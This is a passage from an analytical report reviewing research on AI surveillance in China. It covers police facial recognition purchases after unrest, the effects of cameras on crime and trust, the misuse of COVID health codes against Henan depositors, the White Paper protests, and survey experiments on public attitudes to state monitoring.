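The researchers took their record of unrest from GDELT, a project whose software reads news reports from around the world and sorts the events in them by type. The record contains 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott something. Censorship could distort such a record, but the researchers note that the authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that counts based on other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, are very similar.

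To measure purchases, the researchers searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those with any of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software. Police and other security bodies had signed 28,023 of the matching contracts. The researchers then compared prefectures (cities with their surrounding areas) quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

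Something else, such as a local slump, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used the weather as an instrument, since a thunderstorm can keep people at home but has no obvious connection with police contracts. They combined 18 measures of weather with each other and with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. A statistical procedure called LASSO, which discards weak predictors, then chose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The effect of this weather-driven unrest on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. These estimates are probably too high, because they depend on how the procedure randomly splits the data. The median over 100 splits was 0.24, but unrest still clearly increased purchases. The police also bought more cameras after unrest. Forces that had bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later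 and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs.

It is much harder to tell whether the software works, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore looked at how prefectures with different amounts of the software responded to weather that favours unrest. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (AI × weather) + controls

where "AI" is the facial recognition that the local police had bought up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather model predicts. The controls remove lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affected the whole country. If the software suppresses unrest, β₃ should be negative, meaning that favourable weather brings less additional unrest where the police have more of the software.

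| One standard deviation more of | Change in the effect of favourable weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition bought by police | 25 per cent smaller |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 62 per cent smaller |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | 5 per cent smaller (not significant) |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 1 per cent smaller (not significant) |

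The last two rows are checks. Facial recognition in hospitals and schools did not have a similar effect to facial recognition in police stations, as it should have if modern, well-run local governments simply had calmer cities. Past unrest made no difference either. Cameras without the software did not reduce unrest, which is the best evidence in the study that AI itself matters. The 25 per cent figure is only borderline significant in the simplest analysis, but its statistical significance increases after adjusting for population.

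In average weather, a prefecture with one standard deviation more police software had only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, which is close to nothing, so the earlier figure does not mean that unrest fell by a quarter. Where police had more software and cameras together, there was more unrest in average weather, presumably because they buy this equipment in troubled places. MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* notes that the researchers accept that they cannot estimate the effect on unrest directly. Their results suggest that facial recognition makes the peaks in unrest smaller, which may still be worth a lot to the government if its main danger is a sudden surge of the kind that Kuran described.

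Also, some of the success attributed to facial recognition may be the work of people. Local governments recruit many helpers, often wearing red armbands, to patrol neighbourhoods and visit residents whom the state considers risky. Guo, who did fieldwork in Shaanxi province in 2023, found that many neighbourhoods grade these helpers each month on a ten-point scale. Helpers lose one point for a missed visit and two to five points for letting a complaint grow into collective action. They know what their neighbours want and fear, so they can promise one person help and warn another about the consequences. In Guo's statistical analysis, both cameras and helpers reduced protests, but only helpers made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest.

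Beraja and colleagues checked that police hiring did not explain their result. But that check would probably miss the helpers, who are not formal government employees. A prefecture that buys facial recognition after a protest may well recruit more helpers at the same time. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes digital technology and grassroots organisations as parts of one system. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

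### What the police contracts did for the industry

The title *AI-tocracy* refers to a loop in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases help the firms that make it, and better AI helps the police. The paper tests the second step by looking at firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent, and about half of the additional products were for commercial customers.

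This is probably because the contracts give firms money and access to police data, which they can use to train software for other purposes. The firms had not been growing faster than others before they won the contracts. They also produced more than firms that won contracts from non-police bodies in places with as much unrest, although this difference is not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Rival firms without contracts did not seem to do worse.

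Firms with these police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. This result is fragile, since only about 1 per cent of such firms exported anything between 2014 and 2021 and the calculation gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries. Trade records offer better evidence. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,636 international facial recognition deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies accounted for 44 per cent of China's deals and 24 per cent of America's.

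These countries were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, and their imports had not been rising beforehand. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. The purchases also coincided with other tightening of control, such as bans on opposition parties, so the cameras may be part of a larger programme of repression that would have gone ahead anyway. The buyers' motives matter as much as China's. Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) describes an interplay between Chinese promotion and the ambitions of the governments that buy. Ecuador, one of the first customers, bought a network of 4,300 cameras and said it was reducing the murder rate. World Finance's *Surveillance cameras have become one of China's most valuable exports* notes that overall crime did fall, but Ecuadorians still complained of widespread attacks.

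### Crime, safety and satisfaction

Most cameras in China film people who don't intend to protest, and a government could reasonably hope that these people will be grateful. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used data on Chinese cities from 2014 to 2019 to examine whether cameras reduce crime, make people feel safer and increase their satisfaction with the government, which are the steps towards performance legitimacy.

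Some cities happened to have camera manufacturers before the great expansion began, and those cities went on to install more cameras. Using this difference as an instrument, the researchers found that crime fell significantly faster in cities with denser camera networks. Crimes committed in public view fell more, as one would expect if the cameras were responsible. Where surveillance increased, people felt safer, were more satisfied with the government and worked longer hours. By the researchers' rough calculation, preventing one crime cost $6,373. An earlier draft of the same study (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) put the cost at $5,922 and found that women's working hours increased the most.

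The instrument is sensible but not perfect. A city that makes cameras probably has other electronics firms too, and an increase in good jobs there could reduce crime and make residents happier even if the cameras had no effect. The larger effect on visible crimes is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Crime in China is also hard to count. ChinaFile's *The Police's Strength Is Limited, but the People's Strength Is Boundless* reports that there is much more crime than official statistics record, and that volunteers handle minor incidents in place of the police.

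Satisfaction with the government is the closest measure of perceived legitimacy in these studies, but people can be satisfied with how the authorities deal with burglars without believing that the Communist Party has a right to rule. Such satisfaction may also disappear when results get worse, whereas legitimacy in Weber's sense was supposed to sustain a regime through bad times. In addition, people in an autocracy may not always tell interviewers the truth about how satisfied they are.

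Liang and colleagues studied the second step, the feeling of safety, in more detail. They matched 22,572 police contracts for cameras in 290 cities, signed between 2013 and 2017, with a national household survey of 11,411 people from 2016 and 2018. In cities that had spent more per person on cameras, local residents felt safer and were less afraid of burglary, of walking alone at night and of becoming a target by displaying wealth. Among people who had moved to the city from elsewhere, the researchers found no significant overall effect on feelings of safety or fear. Cameras made these migrants feel safer only if they had social ties, and ties to neighbours helped more than ties to people further away.

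These effects are far smaller than the study's summary suggests. The study's estimate is that perceived safety rises by 0.020 units for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of spending on cameras, so 10 per cent more spending would raise it by about 0.002 units (0.020 × ln(1.1)). The figure in the summary is 0.2 units, about a third of a standard deviation, which is a hundred times as large. Doubling the spending would add 0.014 units, around 2 per cent of a standard deviation. The difference between locals and migrants is also less certain than it looks, because one of the two tests for it is only weakly significant.

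The researchers also used earlier protests as an instrument for camera spending. *AI-tocracy* confirms that police buy cameras after protests, so the two are linked, as the method requires. But protests may also affect how safe people feel for years afterwards in ways unrelated to cameras, which would make the instrument invalid. China already had one of the world's lowest official homicide rates, 0.46 per 100,000 people against a global average of 5.6, so there may have been little fear for cameras to reduce.

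In the study, the cameras made people feel safer only in cities where trust in the local authorities was high, and had a negligible effect where it was low. This makes sense, because a camera is reassuring only to people who trust whoever is watching. It also suggests that cameras may benefit a state that people already accept but do little to win acceptance for one that they don't, contrary to what a government would hope. Migrants, who often have worse access than locals to housing, jobs and health care, might be another group that cameras do little to reassure.

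### More arrests, slower growth in welfare

Surveillance can also change how officials treat people. Xu argues that when people hide their political views, known as preference falsification, a ruler cannot tell committed opponents from people who are merely discontented. The ruler then has to keep the discontented happy, for example with welfare and public services, so that they won't join the opponents. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than buying off everyone, and the ruler has less reason to be generous to everybody else.

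To test this, Xu relied on Golden Shield reaching some of China's roughly 3,000 counties earlier than others. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase, which consisted of databases and identity checks, by 2005, and the others finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups of counties, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes lasting differences between places but assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the system. Counties with the finished system spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than that trend predicts. A second method, which allows for the possibility that heavy past spending led to earlier completion, gave 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

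Spending on welfare and agriculture still grew in those counties, but more slowly, while spending on education was not significantly different. The shortfall in welfare and agriculture was about 60 per cent larger than the additional spending on security, so local officials were not simply moving money from one budget to the other.

For the second phase, Xu studied 660 counties that took part in three waves of a pilot project for street cameras. The data on repression came from a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners, which has 4,531 usable cases between 2006 and 2017. Once the cameras were working, pilot counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others, when the average was 0.13. The result holds without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest. By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents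 to arrest, or that people may have learned to hide from the cameras.

The result on arrests is fairly convincing, because pilot and non-pilot counties had followed almost identical trends before the third wave of cameras. The results on public services are weaker. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first systems were finished. The ministry also gave the early prefectures awards for excellent work, so their police may have been unusually ambitious. In the camera pilots, the numbers of pupils and welfare centres did not change significantly. Hospital beds fell by 2.4 per cent relative to other counties, and harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops fell more. Xu counts harvests as a sign of government support for farming, but they would also shrink in a pilot county that was turning its fields into suburbs.

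### Quiet is not acceptance

*AI-tocracy* measures unrest, and a lack of unrest could reflect either contentment or fear. Beraja himself told MIT News that the technology seems effective in "chilling unrest". The arrests in Xu's research point towards fear, as does a later study by Xu, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). That study found that digital surveillance discourages political participation, as surveillance by people does, and that it can spread without much resistance because it is unintrusive.

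The findings on satisfaction can also be true, because a camera network may please a large majority by catching thieves while helping the police arrest a few hundred activists a year, whom most people never meet. Many of the Chinese citizens in Guo's survey cared about privacy but did not think that surveillance put them personally at risk, and the sample had too few people from regions such as Xinjiang. *AI-tocracy* also provides little evidence about Xinjiang, since its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of the region's police AI contracts. The favourable evidence therefore comes mainly from people who have the least to fear from the cameras. It shows that a state can gain some perceived legitimacy from surveillance that also helps it persecute others, which is a good reason not to infer normative legitimacy from surveys.

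Xu's theory suggests a less obvious danger for the majority. If their welfare depends partly on the government not knowing who its opponents are, the surveillance that makes the arrests possible may leave them worse off without their noticing. The evidence for this part of the theory is thin, as the harvest figures show, but the same conjecture about rulers' incentives applies to automated surveillance in general, and so far nobody has tested it better.

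Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that constant monitoring makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more, because they watch themselves and each other. The effect fades, they argue, as people get used to the cameras and reassess the risk of breaking a rule. If they are right, the cameras mostly make people cautious, since people who had come to believe in the rules would have no reason to stop following them.

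### Cameras that search and predict

All these studies describe older technology. The contracts in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019 and those in the study of locals and migrants end in 2017, years before language models could interpret video. The cameras of that period were mainly used to find particular people, but companies already had larger ambitions. In 2017 Yin Qi, the founder of the facial recognition company Megvii, described a search engine for crime that would detect when someone spent too long at a railway station and flag a possible pickpocket, according to the New York Times article *An Invisible Cage*.

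Local governments in China are now buying vision and language models for police to add to old camera networks, so that an officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching footage. The systems also send alerts about behaviour such as a crowd forming or a possibly suicidal person lingering by a bridge. The Financial Times reviewed more than a dozen procurement documents for a May 2026 report, which AI Directory and others have summarised. According to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, the upgrade follows a 2024 government directive issued after a series of violent attacks.

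Security Today's *China is building the world's largest AI-powered surveillance system* points out that the change matters because the new systems reach people who are not on any watchlist. A camera can report a growing crowd, like the one in Leipzig in 1989, without identifying anyone in it. The warning comes perhaps minutes before a protest rather than weeks, but that may be enough time to close a square. The same system could also bring help to someone in danger on a bridge, so one purchase covers both uses.

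False alarms should also become more common, because most people who linger have innocent reasons. Zhang (2026) reported in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that some firms at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 went further, showing cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and even their core motivation. If cameras could read motivation, they would solve the problem that Xu's theory starts from, which is that rulers cannot see what people think. There is no good reason to believe that they can, but police who trust such cameras could detain people for thoughts they never had.

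Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across their camera network on 16 November 2026. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) lists its uses as monitoring crowds, reading number plates and tracking criminal suspects. The police told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that officers would review anything the system flagged and keep personal data for no more than six months. According to *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), the police also said the network was meant to protect national security. Hong Kong's courts have jailed opposition politicians for national security offences, so residents who welcome the cameras as protection against thieves are also accepting a tool the police can use against the opposition.

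## China's pandemic health codes

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese technology companies and local governments built smartphone apps that rated each user's risk of spreading the virus and displayed the rating as a green, yellow or red health code. Everyone could see their own code, whereas few people ever learn what a police camera has recorded about them. For almost three years, the colour determined whether people could board a train, enter a supermarket or leave home.

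### How the codes worked

Tencent launched the first health code in Shenzhen on 9 February 2020, and Hangzhou announced one built with Alibaba two days later. By the end of March almost every Chinese city had its own code, according to Liu's *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (2021), a study based on 38 interviews with users in the spring of 2020.

Users entered their name, identity number, symptoms, recent travel and any contact with infected people. The system combined these answers with test results and with location records from public transport, phone masts and codes scanned at entrances. Thornton explains in *Grid Meets Web* that local governments added much of the remaining data, such as the number of cases in an area, and could change the rules that turned all this data into a colour.

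A green code meant low risk and let its holder move freely. Yellow meant moderate risk and a week of isolation at home, and red meant high risk and two weeks of quarantine. People also needed a series of negative PCR tests to return to green. No law clearly obliged anyone to download the app, but guards at stations, offices and housing compounds turned away people without a green code. The codes also enforced mass testing. *Red, Yellow, Green*, by Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen, describes how people in Shenzhen and Changsha who missed a test had their codes turn yellow a few days later.

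The system made mistakes from the start. One of Liu's interviewees, a student in Tianjin, found in March 2020 that his code had turned red for no reason he could think of, and the helpline could not tell him why. He climbed over the wall of his housing compound to get home and waited there, afraid of what the neighbours would say, until the code turned green again at two in the morning.

Most of the other interviewees, however, complained that guards checked the codes too loosely. Thornton cites a 2020 survey of nearly 6,000 people in which over 90 per cent expressed high confidence in the system. The researcher who published the survey hoped the codes would outlast the pandemic, and respondents may have given the answers they thought were safe. All but one of Liu's interviewees had always had a green code. Still, both sources suggest that many people will put up with false positives when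 they share a policy's aim and think it is working. Most of the people the codes kept at home in 2020 were probably healthy, because most of the country had few infections.

People were much less tolerant when officials tried to use the codes for other purposes. In September 2020 the city of Suzhou tested a "civilisation code", an extension of its health app that scored residents on behaviour such as obeying traffic rules and volunteering. High scorers were supposed to get priority access to public services. The city ended the trial after three days of furious criticism online.

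### The Henan depositors

In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing savings while police investigated a company that held shares in the banks. Depositors protested in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in late May, and more planned to come in June. Several told Chang and Luo (*Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, 2022) that their health codes turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main station. Others never set out because their codes for Zhengzhou turned red while they were still at home in other provinces.

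The city's investigators found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 of whom were already in Zhengzhou. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that the investigators held two officials mainly responsible, Feng Xianbin, who headed a department of the city's epidemic prevention body, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin. The two had decided on the red codes "without authorization" and ordered three others to carry out the decision. One of the three was in charge of "stability maintenance", the Chinese government's term for preventing unrest, and another worked for the city's data bureau. Feng lost his post and his party title, Zhang was demoted, and the city disciplined the other three.

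These were Communist Party punishments, as a Shanghai lawyer pointed out to Sixth Tone, and they left open whether anyone would be held legally responsible for the red codes. The announcement did not explain how the officials obtained the banks' customer lists. The punishments did not stop the practice for long. About three weeks later, some depositors' codes turned red again, and many said the codes turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022).

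The red codes were a poor way to prevent protest. They kept some depositors away, but several thousand others gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch that summer, where police and men in white shirts beat many of them. The codes also turned a provincial banking scandal into a national scandal about surveillance. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reported that hashtags about them drew tens of millions of views, and even Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, warned that such misuse could threaten the legitimacy of the government's fight against the virus. In Beetham's terms, the officials had made their power illegitimate by breaking the state's own rules, and the city conceded this when it punished them.

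### The White Paper protests

On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Many Chinese blamed the lockdown for trapping the victims. That weekend, crowds gathered in cities across the country, many holding blank sheets of paper to represent what censors would not let them say. These White Paper protests were the largest nationwide demonstrations since 1989, according to The Star's *China Covid-19 protest filmmaker sentenced to prison, former lawyer says* (2025).

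The protesters were mainly angry about lockdowns. Freedom House counted 89 protests against COVID rules in November (*China Dissent Monitor 2023*, 2023) and found that the most frequent slogan in the late-November movement was a call to end the lockdown. Wan's master's thesis, *What Were the True Demands of the "Blank Paper" Protests?* (2025), sorted 226 incidents from 26 and 27 November by what the protesters expressed, often assigning one incident to several categories. Restrictions on movement came up 74 times, freedom of speech 58 times, and deaths or injuries linked to the COVID policy 57 times. Health codes had no separate category, although complaints about them could be among the 43 mentions of excessive prevention measures. Wan took the incidents from a single X account that collected anonymous videos, and more than half of the entries come from universities, so the demand for free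 speech may have been less prominent among protesters as a whole.

A legal or political explanation centred on the codes is also only one of several possible explanations for the protests. One contributor to ChinaFile's *China in Protest* listed the Henan scandal as a background cause, alongside a failing economy, youth unemployment of nearly 20 per cent and exhaustion, but called the separate importance of such abuses "somewhat debatable". The contributor thought the immediate trigger was a policy reversal. In early November the central government had signalled that it would relax the rules, but large parts of Beijing then went back into lockdown.

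But the codes can't be completely separated from the policy they enforced. Global Voices (2023) reported that most protesters chanted for freedom and against both lockdowns and PCR tests. The codes made the tests hard to avoid, which is probably the main way they added to the anger. The Henan case also gave people a reason to doubt that a red code had anything to do with health.

Surveys of trust fit this account. Guan, Guang and colleagues (2024), in *The Rally Effect of the COVID-19 Pandemic and the White Paper Movement*, used eight waves of a national survey and found that trust in the central government rose after the Wuhan lockdown of 2020, stayed high for more than two years and fell back to its pre-pandemic level after the Shanghai lockdown of spring 2022. The Henan scandal broke soon after the Shanghai lockdown, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the fall. The government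 seems to have gained support while its policy was protecting people and lost it when the policy was mostly confining them to their homes, as one would expect if its legitimacy depended on performance. Still, Wan concludes from a different national survey that trust in the central government survived and that most protesters wanted a change of policy rather than of regime.

### The easing and the arrests

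On 7 December the government ended most code checks in public places and on journeys between regions, keeping them for places such as care homes, hospitals and schools. People with mild infections could isolate at home, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Freedom House calls the easing the most consequential concession to protesters in its records. The protests probably affected the timing, but the policy was already under heavy economic strain, and the Omicron variant spread too easily for it to work much longer.

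By then the police were already looking for the protesters. Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who advised some of them, said that Beijing police may have used phone location data, either from scanners on site or from health codes, and that police in other cities seemed to have relied on camera footage and facial recognition. Wang's account, reported by Mizzima, is an informed guess. Authorities harassed or detained dozens of people, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). One was Cao Zhixin, a 26-year-old book editor who had attended a riverside vigil in Beijing for the victims of the fire. After her friends began to disappear, she expected to be next and recorded a video asking the world not to forget them. The authorities released her and three friends on bail in April 2023, The Independent reported. In January 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced Chen Pinlin, who had made a film about the protests,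 to three and a half years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". In November 2025 Chinese Human Rights Defenders was still demanding the release of Chen and two other jailed protesters (*China's 'White Paper' Protests*, 2025).

Some of the data also remained after the policy ended. In March 2023 the city of Wuxi publicly deleted a billion records from its health code, with an auditor and a notary watching, but Thornton found that few other places followed. Guangdong province introduced a "residence code" that links people's identity numbers to their addresses. The code lets people into libraries and hospitals, but officials could just as easily use it to keep them out.

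### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, use these events to argue that AI cannot give autocrats the control it seems to offer. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the state acts. With a lower threshold, the state catches more of its opponents but also punishes more innocent people, who may turn against it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "calibration dilemma" and expect governments to respond with "threshold whiplash", tightening control until there is a backlash and then suddenly loosening it, as China did in December 2022.

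The dilemma is real, but the health codes don't fit it well because they were designed to detect infection, not dissent. In Henan, officials used a list to choose which depositors got red codes, so those codes were not prediction errors and no threshold would have prevented them. And in December the government gave up most of the policy, rather than just adjusting how cautiously it classified people.

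False positives also do less harm to a government in some circumstances than the argument assumes. They did little visible damage to trust in 2020. In Xinjiang they fell mostly on a minority whose anger the government could suppress by force, and the fear they caused may have served its aims. In 2022 the restrictions also fell on students and the urban middle class, who were harder to suppress by force. A government can also respond to a flag by quietly reviewing the case instead of locking someone up, so an innocent person may never know they were flagged.

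### Would better AI help?

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that more processing power cannot change the arithmetic of rare events. Suppose that there are 100 real targets among a million people, and that a test flags 99 per cent of targets and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 99 of the targets, but also 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. If the police arrested everyone it flagged, about 99 of every 100 arrests would be wrong.

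But the police could test the flagged people again. If the second test is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it clears 99 per cent of the innocent people still flagged, and a third test does the same.

| Tests that flagged the person | Targets | Other people | Share who are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | About 1 per cent |
| Two | 98 | 100 | About half |
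| Three | 97 | 1 | About 99 per cent |

This works because a target is 99 times as likely as anyone else to fail each test, so each failed test multiplies the odds that a person is a target by 99. After *n* tests,

odds = (100 / 999,900) × 99ⁿ

Three tests miss only two more targets than one test does. A single test that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million would do about as well. Better AI can lower the error rate even though the base rate is fixed, so the claim that it cannot help is arithmetically wrong. Tests of the London police's cameras found that face matching already wrongly flags far fewer than one face in a hundred, although it only has to recognise a face, not predict what someone will do.

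The assumption that repeated checks make independent errors is doubtful. One of Liu's interviewees had had a sore throat and a cough for months, and lied about them when she registered because she did not trust the algorithm to distinguish her condition from COVID-19. If she had answered truthfully, a second or third questionnaire about symptoms would have repeated the first one's error. A PCR test would probably have cleared her, because it detects the virus rather than symptoms.

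Tests for political danger are more like the questionnaires. A journalist or lawyer who often talks to dissidents will look suspicious in phone records, in messages and on camera, all for the same innocent reason. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,999 innocent people flagged by the first test have some such trait that fools every later test as well. After three tests, the police would still have about 1,000 innocent people alongside 97 targets, so only about 9 per cent of those flagged would be targets. More tests of the same kind would not help. A determined opponent who leaves his phone at home might also escape all the tests. Better AI could help by drawing on more varied evidence, and language models could review thousands of alerts that would overwhelm human analysts. But there is no equivalent of a PCR test for dissent, and a system trained on past arrests learns whom the police suspected,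 which may be quite different from who was dangerous.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two other reasons why the dilemma will persist. One is that people adapt. Liu's interviewees showed guards old screenshots of green codes, invented answers to the questionnaires and went to restaurants that checked only one person per group. Some of these tricks get harder as the technology improves. Many cities, for example, added a live clock to the code so that guards could spot a screenshot. Leaving a phone at home is also a poor way to hide, because people need one to enter the underground. So adaptation limits surveillance, but a government with better AI can adapt too.

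The set of opponents also changes, which is a more serious problem for prediction. The calculation assumes 100 fixed opponents, but many of the people who marched in November 2022, like the crowd in Leipzig in 1989, may not have known beforehand that they would. A system that had identified every committed dissident in China on 23 November could still have missed most of the crowd on 27 November.

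The other reason, that officials distort the data, is the most convincing. Beijing punished local officials for outbreaks, so some of them ignored green codes and kept people from Hubei province, where the pandemic began, in quarantine. City governments also kept their data to themselves because it gave them power, as one data official in Hangzhou admitted. A more accurate algorithm would not have helped the Henan depositors, because officials could overrule it. Better software might help the central government catch such officials, for example by searching for codes that turned red without a medical reason, but it would depend on records that the same officials can alter. The Henan investigation began only after depositors had complained online and to journalists, and an autocracy's surveillance and censorship tend to discourage such complaints.

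## Survey experiments on state surveillance

It is hard to tell how much the Henan scandal changed people's minds, because so much else was happening in China in 2022. A survey experiment can isolate that kind of effect. Researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, give each group slightly different information, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other ways, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the information.

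### Vandals and protesters

In *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) report a survey experiment in five countries. They surveyed 1,000 people online in each of Estonia, Germany, Turkey and the United States in September 2022, and 2,462 Russians by telephone that October. They told respondents about a "unified state digital archive" that would make dealing with officials easier, then said that the state could combine it with other data, such as camera footage, to prosecute people who "violate law and order".

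Some respondents received no further information. Others heard one or both of two examples, in which a person could lose access to public transport for breaking a playground bench or for joining an unauthorised protest. In Russia every protest against the government was unauthorised, so the protest example clearly referred to political dissent.

Without an example, 70.1 per cent of Russians approved of the system. Approval was 67.3 per cent among those who heard about a vandalised bench and 45.9 per cent among those who heard about a protest. The average answer on the four-point scale moved by less than a tenth, which suggests that many people went from mild approval to mild disapproval. Approval was 59.6 per cent among those who heard both examples, so a government that wants to use such a system against protesters has a good reason to keep mentioning its use against vandals.

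The protest example also significantly reduced support in Estonia, Germany and Turkey, where 66 to 75 per cent of respondents approved without it. In the United States, 45.9 per cent approved without the example, and adding it did not significantly reduce support, partly because Americans aged 60 and over liked the system more when it could punish protesters. The responses date from 2022, and American practice has changed since.

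Karpa and Rochlitz conclude that the type of regime does not affect approval. Five countries are too few to establish that, especially since only one of the surveys was done by telephone. But people in an autocracy clearly can object to political surveillance when somebody describes it to them, even if they already live with much of it.

### Cameras and phones in China

How much people object also depends on what the state is watching. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) surveyed 2,133 Chinese internet users, most of them young, in the spring of 2023. One online panel supplied 1,049 of them and a second supplied 1,084.

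All respondents read that surveillance helped to catch criminals and control the pandemic. Some also read that the state was collecting and analysing citizens' daily activities, others read that it had used surveillance tools to suppress dissent, and a third group read both. The examples of repression were real cases in which the state used health codes against bank depositors and cameras to monitor property owners campaigning for their rights. Respondents then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

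| Kind of surveillance | Average support | Fall after reading about both monitoring and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | About 3.35 | 4 per cent |
| Cameras in residential areas | About 3.3 | 5.4 per cent |
| Tracking the location of phones | About 2.7 | 11.6 per cent |
| Analysing messages, searches and purchases on phones | About 2.2 | 12.6 per cent |

These percentages leave out 481 people who skipped some other question. A simple comparison of all respondents shows falls of roughly 3 to 10 per cent. Reading about repression had a larger effect than reading about monitoring. Communist Party members were fairly relaxed about monitoring but reacted especially strongly to repression.

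The average respondent supported street cameras and opposed the analysis of phone use, whichever text they had read. Chen and Zhan describe a "resistance threshold" between the two, but "approval threshold" would be more accurate because nobody in the survey had to resist anything.

For *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka asked 4,507 people in China in the summer of 2023 to read one of nine versions of a fictional story about a character called Xiao Zhang. In some versions, Xiao Zhang discovers that the authorities are recording his or her payments, journeys and chats. In others, cameras film everyone in public places. Several versions add censorship, either of Xiao Zhang's own posts or of websites in general. Respondents then said how they would feel in Xiao Zhang's place.

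Positive feelings, such as happiness and security, fell in all eight versions that mentioned surveillance or censorship. Negative feelings rose significantly in only three, and in each of those the authorities were watching Xiao Zhang personally. Guo and Kostka's earlier interviews fit this pattern. One person said "only criminals will mind" cameras, while others described disgust or shock at discovering that somebody was monitoring their private chats.

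Respondents also became less favourable towards the surveillance in the story. But in their views of the government's actual practices, most groups did not differ significantly from people who had read the version without surveillance. Guo and Kostka suggest that respondents were hiding their views of real policies or had rationalised those policies. A simpler explanation is that respondents learned about Xiao Zhang from the story but learned nothing about their own government. Chen and Zhan's respondents, who read about real events, did change their answers about real kinds of surveillance, in the same country and the same year. It is hard to see why fear would have affected only Guo and Kostka's respondents.

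### Informers and software

The East German evidence suggested that digital surveillance might reduce trust in the state less than informers did. Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* tested this on 539 students at two Chinese universities in March 2019. The students imagined that their university had moved them to a worse dormitory without a refund, and that residents were planning to complain to the Ministry of Education. Some then read that the university was using student informers to find out who took part, some that it was monitoring students online, and some that it did not know who was involved.

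Informers reduced trust in fellow residents by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.6 points for online monitoring. Xu measured legitimacy by asking whether students approved of how the university handled student affairs. Approval also fell by 1.4 points with informers but did not fall significantly with online monitoring.

On average, students expected about 44 per cent of residents to join the complaint. Informers cut that expectation by 18 percentage points and online monitoring by 16. In Xu's analysis, these lower expectations explained more of the students' unwillingness to complain than lost trust did. This fits Kuran's account of 1989, in which people wait for others to act first.

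The text about informers stressed betrayal and personal gain, so its wording may partly explain why it upset students. Approving of a university is also very different from thinking that a government has a right to rule. Still, the comparison is the most direct evidence that a state can discourage protest with software and lose less goodwill than it would with informers.

Xu also looked for the same pattern outside the experiment. In August 2015, explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and online censorship increased about tenfold. A national survey was under way at the time. People interviewed in the two weeks after the explosions were less likely than those interviewed just before to think that the law protected public criticism of the government, but they trusted each other about as much. They also thought less of the government, which Xu attributes to the disaster. The disaster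 could also have caused the drop in belief that criticism was protected, although that drop was larger in provinces that had built more camera networks.

### Do bad public services help?

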